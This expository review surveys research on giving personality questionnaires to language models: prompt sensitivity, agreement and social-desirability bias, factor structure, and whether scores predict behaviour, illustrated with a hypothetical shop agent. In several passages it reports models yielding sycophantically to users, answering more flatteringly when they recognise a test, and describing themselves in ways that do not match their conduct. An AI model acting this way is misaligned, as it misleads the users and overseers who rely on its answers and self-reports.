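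A high default leaves little room for a setting to raise the score. Suppose the bicycle shop runs Wren on GPT-5 and adds "very responsible and very hardworking" to SOUL.md. Conscientiousness starts at 4.69, so the line can raise it by at most 0.31 points, whether or not Wren becomes more careful with bookings. An inventory can detect a low setting much more easily because the score can fall much further than it can rise.

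### How much the answers vary

The Mainz models gave similar answers when the researchers repeated the same questions, but this is little evidence that their answers would stay similar if the format or wording changed. Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that trivial changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces or reordered options, could change a model's accuracy on a task by up to 76 percentage points. In 2024 Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli reported that scores on personality questionnaires also depended on how the prompt presented the question.

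Tosato and colleagues measured this sensitivity on a larger scale. Their framework, PERSIST, covers 25 open models and more than two million answers. The experiment on reasoning added two Claude models. They used the BFI and a 27-item test of the three "dark" traits. For each item, they calculated the standard deviation of a model's answers over many runs, usually 250, changing the order or wording of the items between runs. Outside the reasoning experiment, the temperature was 0, so the model always chose its most probable token and the variation came almost entirely from the changes to the input.

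Changing the order of the questions was enough to change the answers, but only when the earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation history, since order can't affect a model that sees each question in a fresh context. Keeping the history made answers much more variable in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones. Larger models may be better at keeping new answers consistent with old ones. The size at which the effect reverses is uncertain because the comparison included only four larger models.

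The researchers also prepared 100 paraphrases of each question. Paraphrasing added more variation than reordering did in the four largest models, with no clear difference in the smaller ones. Some of the original statements make little sense for a language model, so they wrote versions that suit one better. For example, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". Answers to the adapted versions varied about as much as answers to the originals, so odd questions alone don't explain the instability.

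A detailed character description doesn't always make a model's answers steadier. Answers varied less when the model played a Buddhist monk and more when it played a person with schizophrenia.

Reasoning before answering made them less steady. In the GPT-OSS models, answers varied more with each increase in reasoning effort, and Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models also varied more with reasoning than without it. Yet in GPT-OSS and Qwen3, the models became more certain of each answer. The measure of uncertainty was perplexity, which for a single answer of probability *p* is

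exp(−log *p*) = 1/*p*.

An answer with a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one with a probability of 0.9 has a perplexity of about 1.1. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification in each run and then gives the answer that follows from it. For example, Wren might reason in one run that it once double-booked a Tuesday and confidently choose 3 for "Is a reliable worker". In another, it might reason that it now checks the calendar twice and choose 5 just as confidently. The reasoning experiment used a temperature of 0.6, so a long justification could diverge at many points.

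Even the models above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations of more than 0.3 points on the five-point scale. The paper treats this as a serious instability, but a model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the remaining run has a standard deviation of 0.3. Trait scores should vary less than single answers, because each averages several statements. If nine answers each had a standard deviation of 0.3 and varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.3/√9 = 0.1. It would be larger if a new question order pushed all nine answers the same way.

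The paper's suggestion that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour goes beyond the evidence, because larger models were more consistent and the experiments measured only questionnaire answers. However, Tosato and colleagues point out that part of the improvement with size may be artificial, since a model whose answers are nearly all 5 has little room to vary.

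A model's scores can also vary widely from prompt to prompt even when its alphas are as high as those Serapio-García and colleagues found. They changed the self-descriptions on purpose, and alpha rises when all the answers about a trait change together. PERSIST counts any change in an answer as instability, even when all the other answers about that trait change with it.

Language can shift a score more than question order typically does. *Cultural bias or universal traits?*, a 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science*, gave the BFI-2 in English and Chinese to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat, with 30 runs per language. It also tested Le Chat in French because its developer, Mistral, is French. PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* reports that GPT-4o's openness score was 4.74 in English and 4.03 in Chinese. The score averages answers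 to 12 statements, so the gap is the same as answering eight or nine of them one point lower in Chinese.

DeepSeek-V3's score moved the other way, from 4.38 in English to 4.81 in Chinese. The effect of language must therefore depend on the model, possibly on its training data. If the Chinese statements were just harder to agree with, both models should have scored lower in Chinese. The models also didn't match the human averages of their developers' home countries, so the results aren't evidence of national character. Each model's answers were fairly consistent, so 30 runs in English would not have revealed the different score in Chinese.

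Some models also answered differently from one occasion to the next. Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?* reports that in a University of Novi Sad study, Llama 3 and GPT-4o were more consistent over time than GPT-4 and Gemini. A shop comparing Wren's scores before and after an update should therefore use the same language, wording and context both times, and repeat the inventory in several question orders.

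### Which settings the answers follow

If a model is agreeable, careful and curious by default, low settings for those traits should be the hardest to achieve. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, Hsien-Te Kao and Svitlana Volkova tested high and low settings on six small or older models: Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mistral NeMo, Llama 3.2, and Google's Gemma 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. They used about the simplest prompt possible, such as "You have High Extraversion," followed by the instructions and the 50 statements of a short IPIP inventory. They ran each setting 100 times on each model, or 6,000 runs in total.

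The averages below are across the six models, with the lowest and highest model scores in brackets. A perfect result would be 1 for a low setting and 5 for a high one.

| Trait | Score when set low | Score when set high |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 1.5 (1.15–2.19) | 4.7 (4.32–5.00) |
| Agreeableness | 2.0 (1.21–3.39) | 4.8 (4.42–5.00) |
| Conscientiousness | 1.9 (1.00–3.36) | 4.8 (4.38–5.00) |
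| Neuroticism | 1.5 (1.00–2.07) | 4.6 (3.86–4.98) |
| Openness | 2.6 (1.72–3.83) | 4.7 (4.28–4.93) |

Low openness was the hardest setting on average and in five of the six models. Low agreeableness and low conscientiousness came next, mostly because of Claude 3 Haiku, which scored above the midpoint of 3 on these two traits and openness even when the prompt set them low. Low extraversion and low neuroticism were the easiest low settings, although Kao and Volkova give them as examples of difficult settings in their discussion. The result for neuroticism makes sense because the models are already calm by default. High neuroticism was slightly harder than the other high settings, again mainly because of Claude 3 Haiku, which scored 3.86.

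The researchers also checked individual statements, counting an answer as misaligned if, after reverse scoring, it fell on the wrong side of the scale or exactly in the middle. With openness set low, the statements with the most misaligned answers were about ability. GPT-4o Mini gave a misaligned answer to "Am quick to understand things" in 98 percent of runs, and Gemini did so in all of them. For Mistral NeMo and Claude 3 Haiku, the worst statement was "Have a rich vocabulary", at 100 percent. These statements describe intellect more than curiosity, so the inventory may be part of the problem. "Low openness" could reasonably be read as a dislike of novelty, which doesn't imply a small vocabulary.

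When agreeableness was set low, the item "Insult people" most often drew answers that didn't match the profile. Gemma 2, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini gave mismatched answers in at least 95 percent of runs, compared with 1 percent for GPT-4o Mini. Safety training could explain why many models avoid describing themselves as insulting, but GPT-4o Mini's result shows that it doesn't always have this effect. A neutral 3 also counts as a mismatch, so a figure of 100 percent doesn't mean that the model always denied insulting people.

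A trait score can hide a single answer that doesn't match the setting. Nine answers of 1 and one of 5 average 1.4, which looks like a successful low setting. Gemma 2 scored 1.33 on agreeableness when the trait was set low, even though its answer to "Insult people" never matched the setting. For an agent that deals with customers, one such answer could matter more than the other nine.

High settings produced fewer misaligned answers. GPT-4o Mini, Gemini and Gemma 2 had no notable ones, but Llama 3.2 gave a misaligned answer to "Feel little concern for others" in 83 percent of runs with agreeableness set high. For the three models with notable misalignment, Kao and Volkova list ten statements as the worst under high settings, and eight of them are reverse-scored. These models may have tended to agree with statements in general, or they may have struggled with statements that describe the opposite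 of the assigned trait. In either case, a misaligned answer might reflect how the model handles questionnaires more than its character.

### From answers to conduct

Despite these exceptions, prompts have a large effect on answers. In Kao and Volkova's data, the average difference between the high and low settings was 3.2 points for extraversion and 2.1 for openness, the trait with the smallest gap. By comparison, switching GPT-4o from English to Chinese changed its openness score by 0.7 points. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, but question order or language could hardly account for a difference of two or three points. Kao and Volkova changed only the trait and its level between settings, so the prompt must have caused the difference.

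The same design cannot show that the prompt changes what an agent does. A model that reads "You have High Extraversion" immediately before a statement about talking a lot can give the expected answer from the meaning of "extraversion" alone. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may not capture how instability appears in a model's behaviour. Serapio-García and colleagues also had models with assigned traits write social media posts, and the traits affected the posts. But a post, like a questionnaire answer, is text in which the model can display the trait its prompt describes.

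Suppose Wren marks 5 for "Am always prepared" because SOUL.md describes it as careful. That score doesn't show whether the description makes Wren check the calendar twice, because Wren handles no bookings while it fills in the inventory. To find out, the shop would have to give Wren real or simulated bookings, with and without that line in SOUL.md, and count the checks.

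## Whether the questionnaires measure a trait in a language model

A questionnaire score can fail to predict an agent's behaviour either because the agent does not act in line with its traits or because the questionnaire does not measure a trait in the agent. Psychologists check for the second problem whenever they use a questionnaire with a new population, even when that population is human.

### A test on 244 models

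In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) examined whether Big Five inventories describe language models appropriately and capture differences between them, and whether the models' answers reflect internal factors like those in people. They first assessed the content validity of five inventories, meaning how well the statements suit what they are meant to describe, and then gave the best one to 244 models from 49 families.

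Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Artificial Personality Model* that two inventories written for humans, the 44-item BFI and a 120-item IPIP-NEO, did not reach sufficient content validity. Inventories adapted for language models could reach it, and two of them, BFI-LLM and LMLPA, did well. Researchers can therefore fix odd statements about parties and belongings by rewriting them.

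Differences between models, however, accounted for only 3 percent of the total variance in scores. This makes the inventory a poor tool for choosing between models, but it doesn't show on its own that the inventory is invalid. The models may be alike, since most developers train them to behave similarly, and a valid inventory would then give them similar scores.

A comparison of base models with their instruction-tuned versions fits that explanation. It suggested that alignment training shifts scores towards socially desirable traits, an effect that earlier studies of default profiles had not tested directly. The comparison doesn't show whether training made the models behave more agreeably or only describe themselves as more agreeable.

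The answers also did not form five groups. Four of the five scales merged into one, with correlations of at least .92, so any two of them shared at least about 85 percent of their variance (.92² ≈ .85). A shop that picked a model for Wren by its score on one of these four scales would get nearly the same ranking from any of the other three.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet". The second statement is reverse-scored, so its 4 becomes 6 − 4 = 2, and the extraversion score is (4 + 2)/2 = 3, which looks moderately sociable. A model that answered 3 to both statements would get the same score without contradicting itself, so the average doesn't show whether the answers were consistent.

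Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use a formula that separates the two cases. They write an answer *x* as

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*.

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the respondent's trait level, and *ε* is random error. The sign *k* is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a reversed one. The response bias *b* is a tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the statement says. If *F* is the average answer to the ordinary statements and *R* the average answer to the reversed ones, before any rescoring, the estimates are

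*θ* = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2 and *b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*.

The model that answers 4 and 4 has a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1. The model that answers 3 and 3 has the same trait level and no bias. A model that answers 5 and 3 has a trait level of 4 and a bias of 1, so it leans towards talkative but also agrees too readily.

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. People who gave high numbers to statements such as "I worry about things" tended to give low numbers to statements such as "I keep my cool", and their average answers to the two kinds of statement correlated at −.82. Among the models, the correlation was +.68. The share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + *ρ*)/2, where *ρ* is this correlation, which gives 84 percent for the models and 9 percent for the people.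 Across all five traits, the share was 81 to 90 percent for models and 9 to 16 percent for people.

Most of the 56 were open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and five of them gave the same number to every statement. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, were less biased. Their bias matched the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The percentages also describe only differences between models. If nearly all models have similar trait levels, even a modest bias will account for most of the differences in their scores. The study is therefore stronger evidence against ranking models by their scores than against all claims about what models have in common.

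Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, had already found a bias towards agreement in Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They rescored the reversed statements and subtracted their average from the average of the ordinary ones, which gives 2*b*. The model that answers 4 and 4 would score 2. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 scored about 1.5, and GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than 89 percent of people in a large sample. Sühr and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback rewards agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation, because some of the models in the 2026 study leaned towards low numbers.

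Bias can also make an inventory look reliable. If nearly all the statements in a scale point the same way, a model that prefers high numbers will answer them alike, which raises Cronbach's alpha. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks, including tests of risk-taking. Alphas ranged from .85 to .96 where few or no items were reversed, but the average correlation between items fell to near zero where about half were. The same happened in tasks that asked models to choose between two gambles, because a model may prefer the option labelled "B" whichever gamble is riskier. Researchers who use behavioural tasks instead of questionnaires therefore still have to balance the options.

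### Socially desirable answers

Reversed statements don't reveal when a model always gives the more flattering answer. Such a model agrees with "I keep my cool" and disagrees with "I worry about things", so the formula gives it a low neuroticism score and shows no bias.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) detected this bias by giving a 100-item inventory to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in batches of different sizes, with a fresh context for each batch. With one question per batch, GPT-4 scored 3.25 on conscientiousness and 2.87 on neuroticism. With 20, it scored 4.20 and 2.02. Across the five traits, scores shifted by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations, always in the desirable direction.

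The models may have answered differently because they could recognise the test. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect as asking five questions at once. The shift in the models' answers remained when the statements were paraphrased. Reversing all the statements roughly halved it, so agreement bias could explain only part of the shift.

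These experiments date from 2023, and newer models may react differently. But they suggest one reason studies disagree about default profiles. Meyer and colleagues put each statement in a fresh context, and their models scored near the middle of the scale, whereas other studies found an agreeable, careful and calm profile. It isn't clear which result, if either, reflects a model's true level. A shop that tests Wren could give the inventory with all the statements together, then with each in a fresh context, and see how far the scores move.

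### Comparing the factor structure of people and models

A factor analysis gives each statement a loading on each factor, which is roughly the correlation between the two. In people, "talkative" has a high positive loading on extraversion, "tends to be quiet" has a high negative one, and both have loadings near zero on the other four factors. Researchers can run the same analysis on models' answers and compare the loadings. One measure of similarity is Tucker's congruence coefficient,

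*φ* = Σ*ab* / √(Σ*a*² · Σ*b*²),

where *a* and *b* are the loadings of the same statement in the two groups. Suppose the human loadings for the two statements are .8 and −.7. If a model's loadings are .7 and −.6, *φ* is almost exactly 1. If they are .7 and +.6, *φ* is only .14, and the factor looks more like agreement than extraversion. A common threshold for treating two factors as equivalent is .95.

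A stricter method, confirmatory factor analysis, assumes the human pattern from the start and measures how well it reproduces the correlations between the answers. Sühr and colleagues used both this method and an exploratory one on three models, each of which answered the BFI-2 as 100 different personas. None of the models produced the five clean blocks of statements found in human data. On the comparative fit index, for which .95 is acceptable, GPT-4 scored between .53 and .58 for the full five-factor pattern. Its alphas were still about .9, so checking reliability alone would not have revealed the problem.

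The BFI-2 averages 12 answers into a conscientiousness score because those answers correlate in people. If they don't correlate in models, it is unclear what the average measures, and findings about conscientious people may not apply. Comparisons with human norms also require measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same trait level give the same answers, apart from random error, whichever group they belong to. GPT-5 scores 1.6 standard deviations above the average person on conscientiousness, but without measurement invariance this doesn't show that it is more conscientious.

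*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that human data often fail these tests too, especially when researchers compare populations. The figures from Sühr and colleagues partly support this. With a single factor for each trait, GPT-4's average fit was .74 to .78 and the human fit was .79, all well below the usual standard of .95. With three facets per trait, the human fit rose to .90, while GPT-4's fell to between .50 and .55. Human data come close to the standard when the analysis also includes an agreement factor, but that analysis produced no solution for the models' data.

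Socially desirable answering could explain why four traits merged in the study of 244 models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes how near-maximum agreement with desirable statements can produce one general factor instead of separate traits and inflate alpha. If so, the merged scales may mostly measure how favourably a model describes itself.

### Six requirements for a personality trait

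Four months before their large study, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) compared the published evidence with six characteristics that psychologists commonly require of a trait. They concluded in *LLMs Aren't Human* that language models fully meet none of the six.

| A trait should... | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| be an internal factor | Some coherent answer patterns; signs of latent knowledge of traits | Answers that change with the test format |
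| be stable over time | Similar scores on repetition | Limited stability in one study; few proper retest figures |
| be consistent across situations | Fixed architecture, which could give a stable core | Scores that change with prompts and conversation partners |
| differ between individuals | Some variation between models | A shared, socially desirable profile |
| influence behaviour | Effects of prompted traits on posts, essays and risk-taking | Self-reports that often fail to predict conduct |
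| summarise behaviour well | None cited | Statements that don't apply; refusals to answer; a different structure |

"Fully" is a high standard, and people would not fully meet the third requirement either, because their behaviour varies so much between situations. The evidence on stability over time is more limited than negative.

Some of the evidence against consistency is also weaker than it looks. Many of the cited studies show that models change their answers when a prompt assigns them a personality. A person asked to answer as an introvert would do the same, and that would not show that the person had no personality. Changes caused by question order or answer format are better evidence, because the model was not told to make them.

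The case for internal factors is somewhat stronger than it appears in the table, since steering vectors can strengthen or weaken a trait from inside the network. But a network that can represent anyone's extraversion may not have a level of its own. The objections about individual differences and descriptive value are the most convincing, and the later study of 244 models provides figures for both. The study also somewhat weakens the last objection, because adapted statements can suit a language model even if the five dimensions do not.

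### A trait without the human structure

One reply to these criticisms is to define a trait functionally, as a tendency that recurs across occasions and distinguishes one system from another. Dregger and colleagues similarly define artificial personality by a machine's relatively stable patterns of behaviour. *LLMs Aren't Human* also allows for this approach, and suggests looking for stable characteristics specific to language models, such as how strictly they follow instructions.

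Suppose Wren checks the calendar twice for 95 of 100 bookings, another shop's agent does so for 40, and the figures are similar a month later. Wren's double-checking is then a trait on the functional definition, and establishing that doesn't require factor analysis. Factor structure matters when the shop calls the tendency "conscientiousness" and expects Wren to send invoices on time as well. The label supports such predictions in people because the behaviours tend to go together, but someone has to check whether they also do in agents.

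Researchers who start from the behaviour of models tend to find other groupings:

- Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits such as refusing too often and adding disclaimers. The answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. None had a statistically significant correlation with a Big Five trait, although 25 models are too few to rule out some overlap.
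- In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), narcissism, power-seeking, risk affinity, sycophancy and claims of superintelligence all loaded on one factor in each of three models.
- Dregger and colleagues had people rate conversational agents. Agreeableness and conscientiousness partly carried over from human personality, but extraversion did not emerge as a separate dimension.

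Zhao and colleagues also found stable differences between models in the logs of working agents.

A questionnaire result can meet the functional definition of a trait without measuring personality. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias was stable in direction and size, particularly within one type of test. A steady preference for high numbers recurs and distinguishes one model from another, so it meets the definition, but it isn't what a developer means by personality. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports coherent and relatively stable profiles but does not check them against behaviour outside the tests. Contreras made that check and found that a model's scores had an average correlation of only .09 with human ratings of what it wrote, even though the five factors had alphas of at least .93. A developer who wants to know whether an agent is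 careful with bookings has to define carefulness by how the agent handles them.

### What the trait belongs to

Any study of individual differences must define an individual. Sühr and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary or a population from which each prompt yields one member. A trait could belong to the underlying model, to a persona, or to a running agent with its own memory.

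If the trait belongs to the underlying model, most of the objections apply, because the studies of 56 and 244 models both compared underlying models. The tendencies that models share may still be real, but a standard inventory is a poor way to tell one model from another.

The statistics look better if each persona counts as an individual. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, models with assigned personas had average alphas of .79 to .86 on the BFI, similar to human figures. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared simulated people with real ones, using recent models such as Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. In several conditions, the Big Five statements fell into the same groups as in human data. In most of the others, they did so only after the researchers removed one or a few statements, often a reversed one about openness. The failed match of 2023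 is therefore not a permanent feature of language models. If each persona is a separate individual, it is also no objection that scores change with the persona prompt. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that personas correspond to stable regions in a model's activations, with the helpful assistant as a privileged one.

A persona's answers may still show little more than knowledge of personality. *From Prompts to Constructs* points out that Big Five statements appear word for word in web text, so a model could reproduce the human pattern from its training data. *MindShift* (2025) concludes that a clinical inventory, the MMPI, is valid for language models, partly because prompts moved the scores in the expected direction at least 95 percent of the time. But as with Big Five prompts, a model could produce that result just by understanding the words. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of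 LLMs*, the reliable Big Five scores had almost no correlation with behaviour (.06 to .07).

The philosopher David Chalmers favours something closer to the running agent. In the talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that people converse with virtual entities tied to a thread of memory, not with an abstract model. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss Jonathan Birch's objection that several models may help produce one conversation, which leaves no single mind behind the character. A functional trait doesn't require a mind, so Wren could have such a trait even if its harness sent every second email to a different model, as long as it handled bookings in a recognisably similar way.

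Similarity between underlying models matters less for running agents, since two agents on the same model can differ in persona prompt, memory and harness. The harder requirement is that traits stay stable over time and across situations, because Wren's notes accumulate and the shop can replace any part of the agent. *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026) recommends separating an agent's stable traits from its temporary states and its observable behaviour, so that one hurried morning doesn't count as a change of character. A questionnaire given without the memory store can't separate them, because it leaves out the notes that may be influencing Wren's behaviour.

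## Experiments that compare questionnaire scores with behaviour

The most direct way to check a personality questionnaire is to give it to a model, give the same model a task on which a measured trait should matter, and see whether the score is related to the model's behaviour on the task. Other experiments assign a profile in the prompt and look for its effects on what the agent writes or decides.

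### Twelve models and five measures of behaviour

Han and colleagues, whose study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, questioned and tested 12 instruction-trained models. Six had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The other six were larger and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. Each model filled in the 44-item BFI and a questionnaire about self-regulation, meaning self-control and persistence towards goals. The researchers then adapted four tasks from psychology:

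- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad ones lose them, so turning over more cards is riskier.
- Stereotyping: the model matches names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- Honesty: the model answers factual questions and rates its confidence twice. One score compares its first rating with its accuracy, and another compares the two ratings.
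- Sycophancy: the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's conflicting opinion. The score is how often it gives in.

Honesty has two scores, so there are five measures in all. The researchers ran every questionnaire and task with three standard system prompts, three temperatures and three repetitions, or 27 generations per condition. They took the expected direction of each relationship from human studies. For example, agreeable people tend to conform more, and people with good self-regulation tend to stereotype less.

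About 24 percent of the associations between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5 percent that chance would normally produce. But only 52 percent of the significant ones had the expected direction, and chance alone would give 50 percent. Across all associations, significant or not, the share in the expected direction ranged from 45 percent for neuroticism to 62 percent for agreeableness. By model, it was 68 percent for GPT-4o and 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, neither clearly better than chance. Only Qwen3 235B clearly beat chance, at 82 percent, and one such result among 12 models could be luck.

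An association would have been hard to detect in this part of the experiment, because the regressions compared runs of the same model that differed only in temperature, random variation and a bland system prompt. A model that always called itself agreeable and always gave in to users would have shown no association, since neither its score nor its behaviour would have varied. The result is therefore good evidence that small fluctuations in a model's answers don't predict its behaviour, but weaker evidence about large differences in character.

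The second part created larger differences on purpose. Han and colleagues used three prompting methods from earlier research to write persona prompts for high agreeableness and high self-regulation, then tried to predict from a model's scores whether the persona prompt was present. They used logistic regression, in which each standard-deviation increase in a score multiplies the odds that the prompt was present by e^*β*. For self-reported agreeableness, one estimate of *β* was 3.95, which multiplies the odds of the agreeable persona by about 52. For sycophancy, the corresponding *β* was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03.

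Only one of the three prompting methods detectably raised sycophancy (*β* = 0.32). The self-regulation persona had no significant effect on risk-taking with any method, although it strongly raised self-reported conscientiousness and lowered self-reported openness. The persona prompts thus changed the models' self-descriptions but hardly changed their decisions. However, Han and colleagues tested each persona on only one kind of decision. An agreeable persona that doesn't change a model's view of a moral dilemma might still make a shop's agent quicker to grant a refund.

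### Asking about a specific intention

Another possible explanation is that the questions were too broad. "I see myself as someone who is cautious" covers driving, money and friendships, so expecting it to predict how many cards someone turns over may be unreasonable. Even in people, a correlation of about .30 between a trait and a single behaviour is fairly good. Several of the same researchers tested this explanation in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, with 11 models and the same four tasks.

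The researchers replaced the Big Five with the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to this theory, the best predictor of an action is the intention to perform it. That intention depends on the person's attitude to the action, whether other people seem to expect it (the subjective norm), and whether the person feels able to do it (perceived behavioural control). The questions have to name the action and its setting, as in "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, intentions and behaviour correlate at about .47.

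Each set of questions had two versions, which named different policies. For the card game, one version was about avoiding losses and the other about seeking gains. The model answered the questions and then did the task, in the same conversation or a separate one. Nobody told it to act consistently with its answers. The table gives the average correlation within models for the most predictive set of questions on each task.

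| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |
| Stereotyping | −.59 | −.66 |

In the same conversation, the Big Five trait that best predicted behaviour in each of the first three tasks had a correlation of only .06 or .07. The specific questions had an average correlation of .40 across those tasks, even with the less predictive sets included. The traits therefore explained about 0.5 percent of the variance, and the specific questions about 16 percent. Only three of the 88 combinations of model, task and Big Five trait were significant, and two of those correlations were in the opposite direction to the one expected.

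It is less certain that the Big Five predict behaviour worse in models than in people. For risk-taking and sycophancy, the confidence intervals reached as high as .21, so they exclude a correlation of .30 but not one of .20, which the researchers regard as the usual upper limit in people.

The relation was reversed for stereotyping, where models that stated a stronger intention to categorise without bias made more stereotyped associations. The researchers had expected something like this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. They suggest that safety training shapes a model's explicit statements more than its associations. A shop that relied on such statements to choose a fair agent could end up with a more biased one.

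### When the questionnaire changes the behaviour

Much of the improvement probably came from the questions themselves. Statements about deferring to others when uncertain are close to an instruction to defer. The models gave in to the user in about 0 percent of dilemmas after questions about independent judgement, 43 percent after questions about deferring, and 55 percent with no questionnaire in the conversation. In the card game, they turned over an average of 8.1 cards after questions about avoiding losses and 18.9 after questions about seeking gains. The correlations combine both versions of each questionnaire, so they partly measure how far each version moved the answers and the behaviour together.

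The comparison with the Big Five is therefore uneven, because a Big Five inventory doesn't name a policy for the model to adopt. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that naming the behaviour is the advantage they wanted to test. That is reasonable for people, who have intentions before anyone asks about them, but a model may form the intention only because it was asked.

Even the Big Five inventory changed behaviour when it stayed in the conversation. Sycophancy fell from 55 to 17 percent, and the average number of cards rose from 8.9 to 13.2.

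Using separate conversations removes this influence and most of the questionnaires' predictive power. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in both arrangements (a correlation of .59), but their actual sycophancy in one was unrelated to that in the other (−.02). The link between answers and behaviour weakened least for honesty, mainly because of three models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of .86 to .97 in separate conversations, while seven others had .15 or less. Across all four tasks, only Haiku and the Llama model kept a clearly positive correlation. Qwen3 235B, the exception in the earlier study, fell from .72 to −.14.

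The researchers also tried 30 varied character descriptions to see whether a definite identity would make behaviour match answers more closely. The results apply to persona prompts in general, since the characters weren't Big Five profiles. The characters made answers more consistent between conversations in 75 percent of the combinations of model and task. But the correlation for sycophancy rose only to .09, the one for honesty fell to .38, and the overall correlation didn't return in any model where it had disappeared.

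Big Five scores did somewhat better when used to compare one model with another. Models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks, as would be expected in people. But models with higher openness scores were more prone to stereotyping, which is the opposite of the human pattern. Both results are uncertain because they come from only 11 models.

### Questions about the habits of language models

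Contreras compared 25 models and tested another explanation, that human traits are the wrong ones to ask about. Each model took his questionnaire about the habits of language models, answering every item 30 times in fresh conversations. He then collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary requests. Three judge models rated all the replies and 151 people rated 300 of them, using statements that matched the questionnaire's five factors.

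| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judge models | Human ratings and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |

The last column shows that people and judge models largely agreed about how the models differed, so there was something for the questionnaire to predict. Unreliable ratings can't explain the failure either. If two measures have reliabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, the highest correlation one can expect between them is

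√(*r*₁*r*₂).

For guardedness, the human ratings had a reliability of .62 and the questionnaire's reliability was close to 1, so a perfect relation would have produced a correlation of nearly .8. The observed correlation was −.14. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's questionnaire score for guardedness was slightly below average, but human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average.

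Verbosity was the partial exception. Its correlation of .40 is about 71 percent of the highest value the ratings allowed, though the confidence interval includes zero. Self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words in the replies. Verbosity is mostly a matter of wording, whereas the questionnaire did not help predict guardedness, which includes the decision to refuse a request.

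Contreras measured the same habits with two kinds of questionnaire items, statements to rate and short scenarios with four possible responses. The models' rankings on the two were unrelated (an average correlation of −.07), so what a model said it generally does did not predict what it said it would do in a particular case.

The sample of 25 models was small, and Contreras estimates that about 50 would be needed to confirm a correlation of .40. Some habits may also have had little chance to appear in only 20 requests. But the upper confidence limit for the average correlation with human ratings was only .18, so a moderately strong relation across the five factors is unlikely. Records of agents at work show a similar gap between questionnaire scores and behaviour.

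For responsiveness, self-reports agreed much better with the judge models than with human raters, and differences in length and formatting did not explain this. The evidence for the difference is modest (*p* = .04 in a single test), but researchers in other studies who check a questionnaire only against a judge model might conclude that it works when human raters would disagree.

### How role and style change the impression an agent makes

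If questionnaires are a poor guide, researchers can skip them and measure directly what a persona prompt changes. The easiest change to measure is how the agent sounds. Nagao and colleagues, who compared assigned traits with roles such as salesperson, also varied the expressive style requested in the prompt. They combined six personality settings (no trait, or one of the five set high) with three roles and three styles (emotional, rational or unspecified). They generated 20 dialogues for each combination, for a total of 1,080 in English and another 1,080 in Japanese.

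For English, the table shows roughly what percentage of the variation in a judge model's ratings each factor accounted for. Combinations of factors and random variation accounted for the rest.

| Rated trait | Assigned trait | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31 | 25 | 4 |
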